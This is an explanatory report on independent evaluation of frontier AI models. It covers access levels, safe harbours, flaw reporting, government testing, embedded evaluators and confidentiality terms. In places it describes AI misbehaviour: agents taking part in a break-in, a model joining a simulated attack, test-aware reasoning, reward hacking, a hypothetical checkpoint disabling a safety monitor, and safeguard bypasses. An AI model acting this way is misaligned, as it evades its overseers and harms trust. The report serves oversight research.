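Companies have reason to limit access because word probabilities can reveal a model's size and design to a rival, and an evaluator who works for several companies may carry know-how between them. Charnock and colleagues reply that evaluators can sign confidentiality agreements and use expiring accounts to work through a controlled connection, while the weights stay on the company's servers. They consider AL2 "clearly within reach" and note that companies have already offered many of its parts at some point, such as retraining and word probabilities. As of January 2026, they knew of no outside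 evaluator who had tried white-box access on a closed model.

Their findings on time are less encouraging. The EU code treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations, but outside evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a week or less, too short for even the lowest level. Charnock and colleagues found no company that had given evaluators more than the 20-day minimum, though their survey relies on public reports and would miss a longer test that nobody disclosed.

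An evaluator with three weeks or less can usually run existing benchmarks and find obvious weaknesses, but can't design new tests or repeat ones that went wrong. Rushed testing can make a model look more or less dangerous than it is, since nobody has time to check whether a surprising success was real. Longer tests take up company staff's time and may delay a launch.

### Testing without an invitation

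Researchers who test a released model without permission may break its terms of service. In 2024, Longpre and colleagues reported that the leading companies' terms prohibited independent research into most sensitive flaws. Companies had suspended researchers' accounts without warning, explanation or a chance to appeal. A suspension can also end a researcher's other projects that need the same model. Some researchers also feared lawsuits.

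The risk affects which questions people ask. Longpre and colleagues describe an incentive to study milder attacks, or to share serious findings only with close contacts. They base this on informal discussions among themselves and with colleagues. Uninvited testers can in principle choose any question, but the most important ones may be those most likely to make them lose their accounts.

They propose a legal and a technical safe harbour. Under the legal one, companies would promise not to sue people who do research in good faith and follow the rules for disclosing flaws. Under the technical one, companies would protect researchers' accounts from suspension. Because a criminal could pose as a researcher, universities or nonprofits would vouch for account holders, or suspended researchers would get a transparent appeal. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation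 and Red Teaming* proposes a version that also requires researchers to preserve privacy and avoid harming users or disrupting the company's business.

According to Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research*, none of seven leading developers offered outside researchers comprehensive protection at the time. People who look for security flaws in ordinary software had more protection, because the US Department of Justice announced in 2022 that it would no longer seek criminal charges for good-faith security research under the main federal hacking law, according to CyberScoop. That policy doesn't stop a company from suing researchers or closing their accounts, and it wasn't written for research into problems such as chatbot bias.

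In January 2026, HackerOne (2026), which runs programmes that reward people for reporting security flaws, published a standard safe harbour for AI research. Companies can use its wording to authorise good-faith testing and protect the people who do it. Each company decides whether to adopt it, so researchers still have to check whether a particular developer has.

### Where to report a flaw

A researcher who finds a flaw also has to report it to someone who can fix it. In *FLARE-AI*, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared 12 reporting channels run by developers, security bodies and public databases. Many of the AI researchers they spoke to did not know about the channels, including those at OpenAI and Anthropic. Only three of the 12 accept anonymous reports, which matters to anyone worried about losing an account. The forms also differ in length, with 7 fields in one and 53 in another.

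The same attack often works on several companies' models, but Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that developers pass reports on to competitors. Someone who finds a flaw therefore has to fill in a different form for each company. The team's system, FLARE-AI, has six required questions and produces a single report that the finder can send to several developers, agencies and databases at once. Staff from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google advised on the design. The team has tried early versions with security researchers but has not yet measured whether the system gets flaws fixed faster.

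### How government institutes test

The UK AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, CAISI, write many of their own tests but get more access than most outsiders. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* describes how the British institute ran hacking benchmarks and multi-step simulated attacks on OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and tested its safeguards. GPT-5.5 was the second model to complete one of the simulated attacks.

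For some safeguard tests, OpenAI and Anthropic have given both institutes several versions of their filters. Charnock and colleagues report that the companies also supplied details of how the safeguards work, their known weaknesses and the scores the filters assign. A tester with those scores can see which wording nearly got through and refine it, whereas an ordinary user would see only a refusal.

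Public money makes the institutes less dependent on the industry, but they still need developers to hand over unreleased models. In Britain, developers do so voluntarily. In the United States, a June 2026 order created a 30-day window for developers to give the government early access to models. Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026) reports that participation is also voluntary and that the order gives the government no authority to approve or block a launch.

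Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026) argue in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* that independent evaluators must be free to make their own judgements, able to run and repeat their tests, and able to keep doing so over time. They studied three joint exercises by an international network of government institutes and found that the institutes leading each exercise also ran the models. In one 2025 exercise, led by Singapore and the UK, Kenya's institute wrote tasks on fraud and phishing and translated test data into Kiswahili, but there is no record of it running a model. The UK institute has the money and equipment that Kenya's lacks, but in September 2026 it ran into trouble over the third requirement, continuity.

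### The access dispute of September 2026

On 9 September, Kelly (2026) reported in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* that Anthropic had left the British institute out of its pre-release tests for the first time. Anthropic announced that it was restricting Mythos 5.1 to a group of American organisations and working with the US government to widen access.

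On 22 September, Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Two days later, Politico reported that the White House had asked both companies to withhold new models from the UK AI Security Institute until American officials had tested them. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg, according to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026). An American official justified the request by saying that US systems had to be secure before partners received the models and that the developers were American companies. Neither company commented. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) described the news as the institute's second blow that month.

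On 11 October, the Telegraph reported that the White House had dropped the request, and The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026) reported it the next day. Butcher (2026), in *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban*, credits lobbying by Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister, and writes that the institute regained access to unreleased models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Neither article names the models that the institute then received. Opus 5.5 and the two GPT-6 models had by then been public for almost three weeks, so renewed access came too late to test those versions before release.

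Butcher calls the original message an order, while the other reports call it a request. The reversal allowed American developers to share their models but did not require them to. The episode shows that a foreign institute's access can depend on the developer's home government as well as on the developer. It is not evidence that either company withheld a model to avoid an unwelcome result.

### Freedom against depth

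The largest developers now let outsiders test their systems, so the 2024 complaint that few companies did so is out of date for them. In January 2026, Charnock and colleagues described outside evaluations as part of the risk assessments that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google carry out before release. Some evaluators now also read reasoning traces. But most of these gains have gone to people the companies invited. For everyone else, the main improvements are the new safe harbour wording and better ways to report a flaw.

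Uninvited testers have an advantage over invited ones because the company doesn't set the scope of their work or review what they write. A researcher who downloads the gpt-oss weights can ignore the limits that OpenAI set for its invited reviewers and publish a result that embarrasses OpenAI without risking a partnership.

The value of that freedom depends on what the tester wants to show. A tester can refute a claim that a safeguard works with one successful attack through the public interface. The shallow access even helps here, because real attackers have the same access. But to support a claim that a model lacks a dangerous ability, a tester needs helpful-only versions, time and often retraining, and for closed models only the developer can supply all of these. Independent outside testing is therefore much better at disproving safety claims than at confirming them.

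Finding a flaw late is a serious problem when the harm can't be undone, as with published weights. It matters less for a hosted model, whose developer can tighten a filter the same day. A late finding may also inform the next release if the new model shares the flaw, and that release may come soon. Anthropic announced Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5.5 within about a month of each other, only slightly longer than the 20 business days the EU code considers appropriate for testing one model.

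## What changes when outside evaluators work inside the company?

Embedded evaluators usually work in the developer's offices, where they can examine the systems around a model as well as the model itself. Charnock, Williams and colleagues point out in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) that inspectors already work this way in nuclear plants, banks and meat plants. The European Central Bank's inspectors, for example, get a lockable office at the bank they are inspecting and read-only access to its systems. METR carried out the first embedded assessment of an AI developer in March 2026, at Anthropic.

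### Why evaluators asked for it

Until recently, outside evaluators often got only the final checkpoint, shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that this is too late. By then the developer's staff may have long been using the model, and a misaligned model could already have started running unsupervised inside the company or tampered with the training of its successor. Many risks also depend on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every use of the model and what staff do when a monitor raises an alarm. Evaluators can't learn about these procedures by prompting the model.

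The break-in at Hugging Face shows both problems. It happened during an internal test, so an evaluation of the release version would have come too late to prevent it. According to Charnock and colleagues, the monitors that read models' reasoning were not running on the cybersecurity tests where the incident began, although OpenAI has reported that its monitoring misses less than 0.1% of internal traffic. OpenAI has since extended its monitoring requirements.

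Training can also hide the evidence. While OpenAI was training o3 for capability, the rate at which the model's reasoning mentioned being tested rose from 2% to over 20%. A model may later stop writing such thoughts down without changing its behavior, and an evaluator who sees only the final version couldn't tell. Reading the developer's own test results doesn't fully solve this. Anthropic's automated alignment tests found no severe misalignment in a reward-seeking model called Hacker-Opus, although the model tended strongly to join in a simulated version of the Hugging Face attack.

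Security is another argument for working on site. A remote evaluator needs login credentials that travel over the internet, and a thief who obtained them might copy a model's weights or remove its safety controls. Evaluators are realistic targets. In August 2026 METR disclosed that attackers had stolen one of its keys to public models and later probed its public-facing systems, though it believes they reached nothing sensitive. An evaluator in the developer's offices can use the developer's devices, and the developer can check what leaves the building.

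### Seven questions to settle first

Charnock and colleagues, most of whom work at GovAI, identify seven questions that a developer and its evaluators need to settle before an evaluation starts. They focus on the risks of a developer using agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) in its internal research and operations.

| Question | Options | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| What can evaluators examine? | Monitoring of internal agents; the agents' security controls and permissions; model alignment | At least all three |
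| How do they gather information? | From systems, staff and documents | From all three, with the same access as employees who do similar work |
| How long do they stay? | A fixed period, a flexible period, or continuously | Continuously |
| When do they assess? | When the developer chooses, at regular intervals, after particular events, or unannounced | All the time, with targeted investigations after serious incidents or major changes |
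| What terms apply? | Access rights, security rules, evaluators' independence, legal protections | Agreement on all of these in advance |
| What does the public learn? | Nothing, that a review took place, a summary, or a detailed report | A detailed report at least every quarter |
| Who hears about a serious problem? | Nobody in particular, a senior safety employee, the board or a similar body, or a government | A named senior employee, then the board or a similar body; in time, a government if these fail to act |

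To assess the monitoring, an evaluator would follow a harmful action through the whole system, checking whether a monitor sees the action, whether it recognises the harm, and whether somebody reviews the alarm soon enough to prevent damage. A reported catch rate means little without these details. In METR's experiments, for example, monitors caught 52% of bad behaviour on average without access to the agents' reasoning and 80% with it. Developers may know least about the final step. Anthropic acknowledges that it has not extensively evaluated the stages where its system summarises alarms and people review them.

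Security controls are the remaining safeguard if the monitors fail. To test them, evaluators could have a capable model try to escape from its sandbox, the isolated environment in which it runs, or check whether agents can obtain passwords and computing power that their tasks don't require. Charnock and colleagues knew of nobody who had tried this in an embedded assessment. To assess alignment, evaluators could test checkpoints from throughout a training run and look for training tasks that reward bad behaviour. They could also ask the company's researchers whether they expect today's alignment methods to keep working for the next three, six and twelve months.

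Charnock and colleagues recommend that evaluators see what an internal risk assessor or a senior alignment researcher sees, and that the developer have to give a specific reason for refusing any request. They also want evaluators to be able to talk to staff, because the people who run a safety system know things that aren't written down. They favour a continuous presence because companies change their monitoring often, so a finding from a three-week visit may soon be out of date. If that isn't yet feasible, they would accept regular visits of flexible length in the meantime.

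Developers have reason to hesitate, because evaluators in the office may overhear trade secrets unrelated to their work. Companies can seat them away from other teams, log what they open, and make them wait before joining a competitor. US law already makes certain senior bank examiners wait a year before taking paid work with a bank they examined. Charnock and colleagues suggest that under strict rules, evaluators might in some ways be a smaller risk than employees, who may be free to go straight to a rival.

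The legal risk is harder to remove. An American court once made the bank Capital One hand over a consultant's report on a data breach, and a court could also order a company to hand over an evaluator's notes. While embedding remains voluntary, companies can avoid this risk by keeping evaluators out. Evaluators are also scarce, so an organisation that sends people to work inside one developer may have fewer left for pre-release tests. Charnock and colleagues think the benefits substantially outweigh these drawbacks. They may be right, but the only evidence so far comes from a few short engagements.

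### The first engagements

One METR employee spent three weeks at Anthropic testing what some of the company's monitors covered and how well they recognised bad behaviour. METR's account does not mention any test of what happens after an alarm.

METR's second engagement was an investigation with Redwood Research into how OpenAI's agents had behaved in the Hugging Face incident. The investigators worked at OpenAI's offices in July and August, staying six days instead of the planned two. They had roughly 1,300 transcripts and 1.2 million message-board entries to examine, so they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable and used about $400,000 in computing credits. The investigators could not question the model involved or directly inspect the relevant infrastructure data, and they estimated that the transcripts omitted around 10% of the agents' activity.

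In both engagements, the evaluators found weaknesses in how the companies oversaw their own agents. METR judged that one flaw at Anthropic would have been "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of the company's infrastructure. This is the best evidence so far that embedded evaluators can find problems other outsiders would probably miss. At OpenAI, the investigators could ask staff how they had put the data together, and they requested a fuller set of transcripts when the first set had gaps. Evaluators outside the company can make the same kinds of requests, but getting answers is likely to take longer, especially when the material is sensitive.

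Neither engagement was set up to inform a release decision. The first tested a monitoring system, and the second reconstructed a past incident. In a third, one employee from METR and one from Redwood Research spent three weeks testing OpenAI's internal monitors and again found new vulnerabilities. METR published the results in October 2026.

### From pledges to pilots

In a September 2026 call for the industry to control the pace of frontier development, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the company was "unilaterally committing" to embedded evaluators on an ongoing basis. On 12 September Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pledged to give independent evaluators "employee-like access". Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft expressed general support for the idea. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) welcomed the commitments but warned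 that embedded evaluations "may not amount to much" if evaluators lack access or resources, or if their findings have little influence on decisions.

The two sides then published their own ideas of what evaluators should do. OpenAI named four areas for outside assessors to test and seven principles for them to follow, as Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, reported on 22 September. Nine days later, Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) listed four claims that a developer must be able to make with confidence if it is to continue safely:

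1. Training did not encourage the model to subvert its developers' controls.
2. Strong tests find no tendency to do so.
3. The model never attempted it during internal use.
4. Monitors would detect the reasoning behind an attempt.

On 16 November OpenAI announced pilots with Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. The commentator Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that OpenAI presented the pilots as part of its commitments under the White House Accord and did not mention Altman's pledge. He suspects that OpenAI is retreating from that stronger pledge, though he praises its choice of evaluators and notes that nobody forced it to invite them.

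| Evaluator | Question | Access |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Do models covertly work against their developers, and would safeguards detect it? | At first, selected released and unreleased models, checkpoints, training data, test results, monitoring systems and flagged behaviour, with help from researchers |
| METR | How did models misbehave in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, including in ways its own tests may have missed? | Checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records from that run |
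| Transluce | How well do OpenAI's alignment tests capture deception, manipulation and reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in how its work is scored? | A handful of models with their raw reasoning, including at least one that only OpenAI uses; selected tests, past transcripts and safety case documents |
| Goodfire | What can a model's inner workings reveal about problems during training? | Model internals, which Goodfire analyses with its own software |

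*A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026) describes Apollo's plan to send six people for four months. If all six work full time, that is about 35 times the labour METR put into its visit to Anthropic. Transluce's pilot lasts six weeks from early December, and OpenAI must approve each member of the team. METR's work on the training run is a first phase, and OpenAI has preliminarily agreed to a second assessment, which would cover the company's monitors. Goodfire is sending some of its researchers.

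These terms give evaluators much more than OpenAI's outside testers got for GPT-5, but they are narrower than Altman's pledge. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes the organisation's access as "not comparable" to an employee's. Transluce can ask for more during the pilot, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will publish what it asked for, what OpenAI refused, and how this affected its conclusions. The two have also agreed to aim for a more complete assessment, with broader access, in early 2027, but have not settled the details.

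The restriction on at least one assessor's conversations with staff also weakens a main argument for working on site, that evaluators can learn what the documents leave out. Many AI safety researchers told NPR that the programme falls far short of what OpenAI promised.

Transluce explains how OpenAI's protocol for oversight and disputes in the programme applies to its own case. A disagreement about access, redactions or other conditions goes first to Transluce's contact at OpenAI, then to the company's executives and the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. If that doesn't resolve it, Transluce can raise its concerns with the committee directly. The committee will also receive Transluce's complete findings. This is close to what Charnock and colleagues recommend for serious or unresolved concerns. They also want the developer to name a senior employee accountable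 for its response, and to publish which recommendations it will adopt.

### The dispute over Apollo's scope

In early December, less than three weeks after the announcement, Apollo's head of research, Alexander Meinke, complained on social media that OpenAI understood the whole assessment to cover only "one part of one model's training". OpenAI called this a mischaracterisation (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit*).

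The November announcements described a broader arrangement. Apollo expected to assess models "throughout training, evaluations, and internal deployment", and OpenAI listed all four of Apollo's claims and promised access to models and checkpoints in the plural. If Meinke's description is accurate, evaluators could judge the first claim for at most part of one model's training. They could not test the third, because it concerns what models do after employees start using them. But OpenAI had promised only "selected" models and "relevant" data, and only for the first of two stages, while Apollo had described its own access as "scoped". OpenAI could therefore narrow the work considerably without contradicting the wording of its announcement, so the public terms don't settle who is right.

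EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reports that Apollo had already said the terms of the limited arrangement did not meet its standards for a credible embedded evaluation. Researchers at an organisation called Nightingale warned that Apollo might be unable to reach a definitive result.

A narrow scope isn't necessarily a problem. METR's first assessment also covers a single training run, but METR is asking about that run, and OpenAI announced the limit from the start. Apollo wants to know whether OpenAI's models ever work against their developers, which it can't learn from a small part of one model's history, however long its team stays.

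### What Anthropic has done

Anthropic opened its offices to METR six months before Amodei's pledge. Since the pledge, METR has published two outside reviews of the company's August 2026 risk report, one in October on misalignment in high-stakes settings and one in November on automated research. It also published a summary of its pre-release evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5 in September. These checks are useful, but METR was already doing this kind of work, reviewing reports and testing finished models. This work does not fulfil the promise of an ongoing embedded arrangement, in which evaluators would follow changes in Anthropic's internal systems and look into problems as they arise.

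### Is an embedded evaluator independent?

OpenAI's pilots differ in design, but they all fall between joint and independent evaluation. Apollo wrote its four claims before OpenAI announced the pilot, and OpenAI adopted them with minor wording changes. METR sets its own priorities and chooses its own experiments, but only within the training run and the access that the two organisations agreed on. In both cases OpenAI has some influence over what the evaluators examine, but the evaluators choose their methods and reach their own conclusions. Transluce can run some of its own tests, but its main task is to judge tests that OpenAI wrote, so its pilot resembles a methodology review with much better access.

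Of the four pilots, Goodfire's is the closest to joint work. Its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers, who will use the findings to make safety improvements, and Goodfire will publish what it learns as the collaboration goes on. Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement looks a lot like contract work. But it may change a model sooner than the other three pilots, because its findings go to the people training the model.

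Embedded evaluators are least independent in their access. They see more than anyone else outside the company, but the company approves their staff, chooses the models and decides on further requests. Transluce is more independent in its funding, since it accepts no payment from OpenAI beyond computing costs, equipment and a place to work. Evaluators in the pilots are partly independent in publishing, because Apollo and Transluce write their own reports but OpenAI can ask them to remove confidential material.

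The announced terms do not give any of the four evaluators a vote on a release or the power to stop one. OpenAI's leadership still decides, but the evaluators have a chance to be heard earlier than before. OpenAI says the first assessments focus on models during training and internal use and will complement its safety cases, so a finding could in principle reach the reviewers before employees get a model, or well before the public does. Transluce's findings will also go to the board committee that oversees those decisions, but the committee doesn't have to act on them, and OpenAI has not made any planned release wait for a pilot to finish.

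## What may evaluators publish, and what must stay confidential?

OpenAI has outside evaluators sign non-disclosure agreements before it shares private information with them. In November 2025 it published excerpts from some of these agreements, which show in unusual detail what an evaluator gives up in exchange for early access.

### OpenAI's contract terms

The contracts allow the evaluator (the "Supplier") to use its findings ("Supplier Work Product") for research, publication and teaching on three conditions. The use must not be commercial, it must not reveal confidential information without OpenAI's advance written permission, and OpenAI must review and approve the text in writing before the evaluator shows it to anyone else.

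The definition of confidential information covers anything the evaluator learns about OpenAI's business, technology or research while doing the work, as well as the findings and the terms of the agreement. An evaluator therefore needs permission even to disclose those terms. The definition excludes information that was already public, that the evaluator already had, or that it properly received from someone else.

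All outputs of a "non-public model" are confidential, and so is anything the evaluator discovers by using one. A model is non-public if OpenAI has not released it publicly by the evaluator's proposed publication date. This rule applies separately to each version and snapshot. Evaluators often test a checkpoint or a helpful-only model that is never released publicly, and the results of those tests stay confidential even after OpenAI releases another version under the same name.

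Another excerpt limits these duties. Information stops being confidential two years after its disclosure, except for trade secrets, which stay confidential as long as they remain secret. Researchers may include results from a generally available version in noncommercial publications without asking OpenAI. They may disclose what a law or court order requires, but must try to limit the disclosure and let OpenAI take part in the proceedings. This excerpt uses different names for the parties, so it probably comes from a different agreement, and some evaluators may not have these protections.

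OpenAI says it reviews publications for confidentiality and factual accuracy, but the excerpts don't limit it to those two grounds or set a deadline for its answer. It has approved detailed reports by METR and Irregular on GPT-5 and by Apollo Research on o1. These approvals show that serious work can be published, but not how often OpenAI refuses. If OpenAI blocked a report, the evaluator would probably need OpenAI's permission to disclose the refusal, too.

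### One finding under these terms

Suppose an evaluator finds that a checkpoint of an unreleased OpenAI model switches off a safety monitor in one in 50 test runs. The evaluator can tell OpenAI at once, but what it can tell anyone else depends on what OpenAI releases and which agreement the evaluator signed.

| What OpenAI does | If OpenAI must approve all publications | If the two-year excerpt applies |
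|---|---|---|
| Has not yet released the model | The evaluator needs written permission | The evaluator needs written permission |
| Releases the exact version tested | The evaluator still needs written approval | The evaluator may publish in noncommercial research |
| Releases a later version | The evaluator needs written permission, since the tested version is still non-public | The same, until two years have passed |
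| Never releases the model | The evaluator needs written permission | The evaluator may publish after two years, except for trade secrets |

Developers often keep training a model after outsiders test it, so the third case is likely to be common. The evaluator could look for the same behaviour in the released version, but the confidentiality clause also forbids the evaluator to use confidential information for anything except its work for OpenAI. A lawyer could argue that using this information to decide where to look breaches the clause. A researcher who had signed nothing and found the behaviour through the public interface could publish it immediately.

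A finding withheld for the full two years will usually concern an outdated model, since OpenAI went from GPT-5 to GPT-6 in little more than a year. The trade-secret exception could delay parts of the finding further. OpenAI would struggle to argue that the behaviour itself is a trade secret, since a trade secret is normally something valuable that competitors don't know. It would have a better case for the training method that caused the behaviour, so the evaluator might be free to describe the problem but not its cause.

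### Vetoes and redactions

Other arrangements give the developer less control, or at least let the evaluator tell readers what is missing. Two METR reviews of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report, published 16 days apart, show the difference. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclose in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that Anthropic could veto the review or redact any part of it. Anthropic redacted nothing. The reviewers made minor changes after its feedback but kept their conclusions. They had agreed to the work before Anthropic announced its new approach to independent evaluators, and they expected later reviews to have different terms.

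A developer's right to redact does not necessarily prevent an evaluator from publishing an unwelcome conclusion. For METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic had a contractual right to have non-public information removed before publication. METR could disclose whether Anthropic had used this right and whether any finding depended significantly on the missing material. METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the models the company had on 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. According to NPR, a recent METR report on how much AI speeds up Anthropic's model development also raised concerns in the field about how close companies are to automating that work.

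METR published its 2026 Frontier Risk Report without developer approval. Under such terms, a developer cannot suppress a conclusion it dislikes, but it has more reason to withhold information from the start. An exit clause, which lets a party leave before the work is finished, could also help the developer avoid bad publicity. If the developer can leave after seeing a draft and take its information with it, the clause works much like a veto. The evaluator can guard against this by keeping the right to announce that the developer left and at what stage.

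The pilots that OpenAI announced in November 2026 fall in between. Transluce has editorial control over its report, but OpenAI sees it in advance and can ask for redactions of intellectual property and other non-public information. Transluce can disclose whether these restrictions meaningfully affect its conclusions. It has access to at least one model that only OpenAI uses, but must not publish results on such models. The final report will describe the working conditions according to AEF-1, a standard for outside evaluations.

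Apollo Research plans two reports, one on training incentives and the other on evaluations, internal use and whether monitors could detect a model's reasoning about subversion. Under the terms Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, "but not simply because a finding is unfavorable". Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions and readers' ability to assess them. It calls these rights to explain its conditions and limits "meta-transparency" and considers OpenAI's agreement to them an essential part of the pilot.

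Information from conversations with employees is harder to publish. Apollo can use it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can disclose the refusal and explain how that limits its conclusions. OpenAI told NPR that it has a process for providing statements about what assessors learn informally. Requiring confirmation can keep employees' mistakes and gossip out of a report, but it can also exclude true accounts of things nobody wrote down, which are largely what evaluators hope to learn from staff.

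Under these terms, Transluce could not publicly report the imagined monitor failure at all if the checkpoint belonged to a model that only OpenAI uses. Apollo could probably publish a conclusion, perhaps with the transcripts removed, and tell readers that the evidence was missing. Readers would know about the problem but would have to take Apollo's word for how serious it was.

### Time to fix a problem

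OpenAI's September 2026 principles for outside assessments, written by Lama Ahmad, the company's head of external safety work, would also give developers time to fix problems before evaluators publish them. Developers could also ask for redactions, Constantin reports. OpenAI wants assessors to examine specific safety claims. Each claim should state the risks and conditions it covers, its assumptions and its limits. Assessors would check whether the evidence supports a safety case, whether staff followed its conditions, and whether training rewarded deception. They would also test safeguards against jailbreaks and study how agents interact with access controls and sandboxes under realistic conditions.

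Security researchers commonly give software companies time to repair a flaw before describing it publicly. This works well for a jailbreak that the developer can block in a few days. It works less well for a monitor failure that the developer may not be able to fix without retraining the model, and that outsiders may not be able to exploit. The repair period also delays the evaluator's publication but not the developer's release. If the developer has a month to fix a flaw but plans to launch in a week, customers may get the model before they can read about the flaw. One remedy would be to let the evaluator publish by the release date unless publication would help an attacker.

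OpenAI's protocol for the November pilots likewise covers responsible disclosure periods.

### What the public and the deciders each learn

A confidential finding can still reach the people who decide on a release. In the imagined case, OpenAI hears about the monitor failure in March and could delay the launch without anyone outside learning why. The board committee that receives Transluce's findings will get them unredacted, so it should also see results that Transluce can't publish.

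Some secrecy may leave the people who decide on a release better informed, because a developer that controls what becomes public can safely give evaluators transcripts and training records that it would never publish. But readers of a heavily redacted report can't judge whether the evaluator tried hard enough to elicit the behaviour it was testing for, or whether the developer's fix worked. Other developers whose models have the same flaw may also not hear about it.

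Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that nobody can develop safety standards from opaque judgements. She points out that researchers have no settled way to measure whether a powerful AI system might try to undermine human control. Companies report scores on alignment benchmarks, but it is hard to tell whether training just taught the models to game them. If she is right, even a trusted evaluator with full access needs its methods criticised by people who can see the evidence.

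A company's leaders also have more reason to act on a finding if customers and lawmakers will read it. It is hard to know how much this matters, because the public would not normally learn of a private warning that leaders ignored.

### Why developers want confidentiality

A report on how training shaped a model may reveal the training method to competitors, and even a score alone can reveal how strong an unannounced product is. These risks are a good reason to remove technical details and sometimes to delay publication until launch, but a weaker reason to suppress a safety conclusion once the model is on sale.

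Published details can also help criminals. The UK AI Security Institute used a specific pattern to get past GPT-5.5's safeguards. Publishing that exact pattern before OpenAI blocked it would have given attackers a working tool. Evaluators can usually avoid this by reporting that the attack exists and how often it succeeds, but not its wording.

A more awkward reason for confidentiality is that a published finding could help a plaintiff show that the developer knew about a danger. For the public, that may be an argument for publishing, but it also gives companies another reason not to invite evaluators.

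Developers also have to consider whether an evaluator can keep their information safe. METR (2026) reported two attacks on its systems that year, treated both as near misses, and spent more on security. In the second, attackers tried and failed to reach internal data through a connection that METR had exposed by mistake.

### Hiding the test from the developer

Evaluators also have test questions to keep confidential. A developer that obtains them can train its model on them, either deliberately or because logged conversations end up in the training data. The model's score may then rise without any gain in ability. In a test of honesty, the model may learn to behave well only on those questions.

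Evaluators reveal their questions to the developer when they send them to a model on its servers. They can ask for zero data retention, a promise that the developer won't keep their prompts or the model's answers. OpenAI offered this to outside testers of GPT-5 "where needed". In Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses 02* (2025), one developer said it would ask evaluators whether it could keep their records. Another offered zero data retention on request but warned this was not always technically possible for new models. Evaluators usually can't check whether a developer has kept such a promise.

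Engineers have proposed technical methods that protect both sides, an aim often called mutual privacy. One method uses a secure enclave, a protected part of a computer that keeps data encrypted even from the machine's owner. The test would run as follows:

1. The developer and the evaluator inspect and approve the testing program.
2. The enclave produces a signed record that lets both sides verify which program it is running.
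3. The developer sends in the model's encrypted weights, and the evaluator sends in the encrypted questions.
4. The program runs the test and releases only the results that both sides agreed to share.

The developer never sees the questions and the evaluator never sees the weights, but both have to trust the maker of the hardware. Computing directly on encrypted data removes much of the need for that trust, but it takes far more computing power.

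Neither method solves every problem, because evaluators often need more than a score. For example, METR could correct its estimate of GPT-5.4's time horizon only because reviewers saw how the model had succeeded, which they could not have done if an enclave had released only the score. If the enclave also released transcripts to the evaluator, the developer would have to let its unreleased model's answers leave the protected system.

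Embedded work makes it harder for evaluators to protect their tests. Transluce, for example, will run any tests of its own on devices and infrastructure that OpenAI provides. An evaluator in this position can withhold some questions and use them later on a newer model. If that model does much better on the questions the developer could have seen than on equally difficult withheld ones, the evaluator has reason to suspect that the model was trained on the exposed ones.

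### METR's codenames

METR works with several competing developers, so it has to keep each developer's secrets from the others and often from its own staff. In February 2026 METR described a policy with six levels of confidentiality, from public to "internally siloed". The levels cover access to unreleased models as well as METR's relations with companies, its policy work and its funding. Staff begin the names of documents and chat channels with the level, so readers know how carefully to treat the contents.

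At METR, only the researchers directly involved in an evaluation may know which unreleased model they are testing, what it can do and when the tests will take place. Nobody else at METR can see the model's answers. The researchers give the model an animal codename, such as "playful-panda", and call its developer the "playful-panda lab", even among colleagues who know the company's name. They also make a secret copy of METR's testing code for each evaluation. New employees practise answering sensitive questions in mock interviews, and METR keeps a log of slips and near misses.

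Some of the rules cover less obvious leaks. Staff must be careful about confirming that METR does not have access to a model, because if they did so whenever it was true, people could infer from a refusal to answer that METR did have access. They should also be careful with the names of calendar events, which can appear on screens outside meeting rooms, and with public prediction markets on subjects they may know about from their work.

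METR's staff may comment on developers only from public information. They may point out that a company's safety framework lacks a part METR recommends, but outside official communications they should not claim that no company has a model close to a certain ability. This protects developers from insinuations, but it also means the public can't take METR's silence as evidence that it found nothing wrong. Secrecy within METR may also make mistakes in an evaluation harder to catch before METR reports it, since fewer colleagues can check the work.

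### The dismissals at OpenAI

Confidentiality rules also bind the developer's employees, who need to know what they may tell an evaluator. On 1 October 2026 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had dismissed three members of its safety team. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers accused of sharing confidential company information* (Sinkewicz, 2026) says the newspaper's sources alleged that the three had shared confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation. CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information* quotes a company spokesperson as saying they had broken its policies and "the trust essential to our work".

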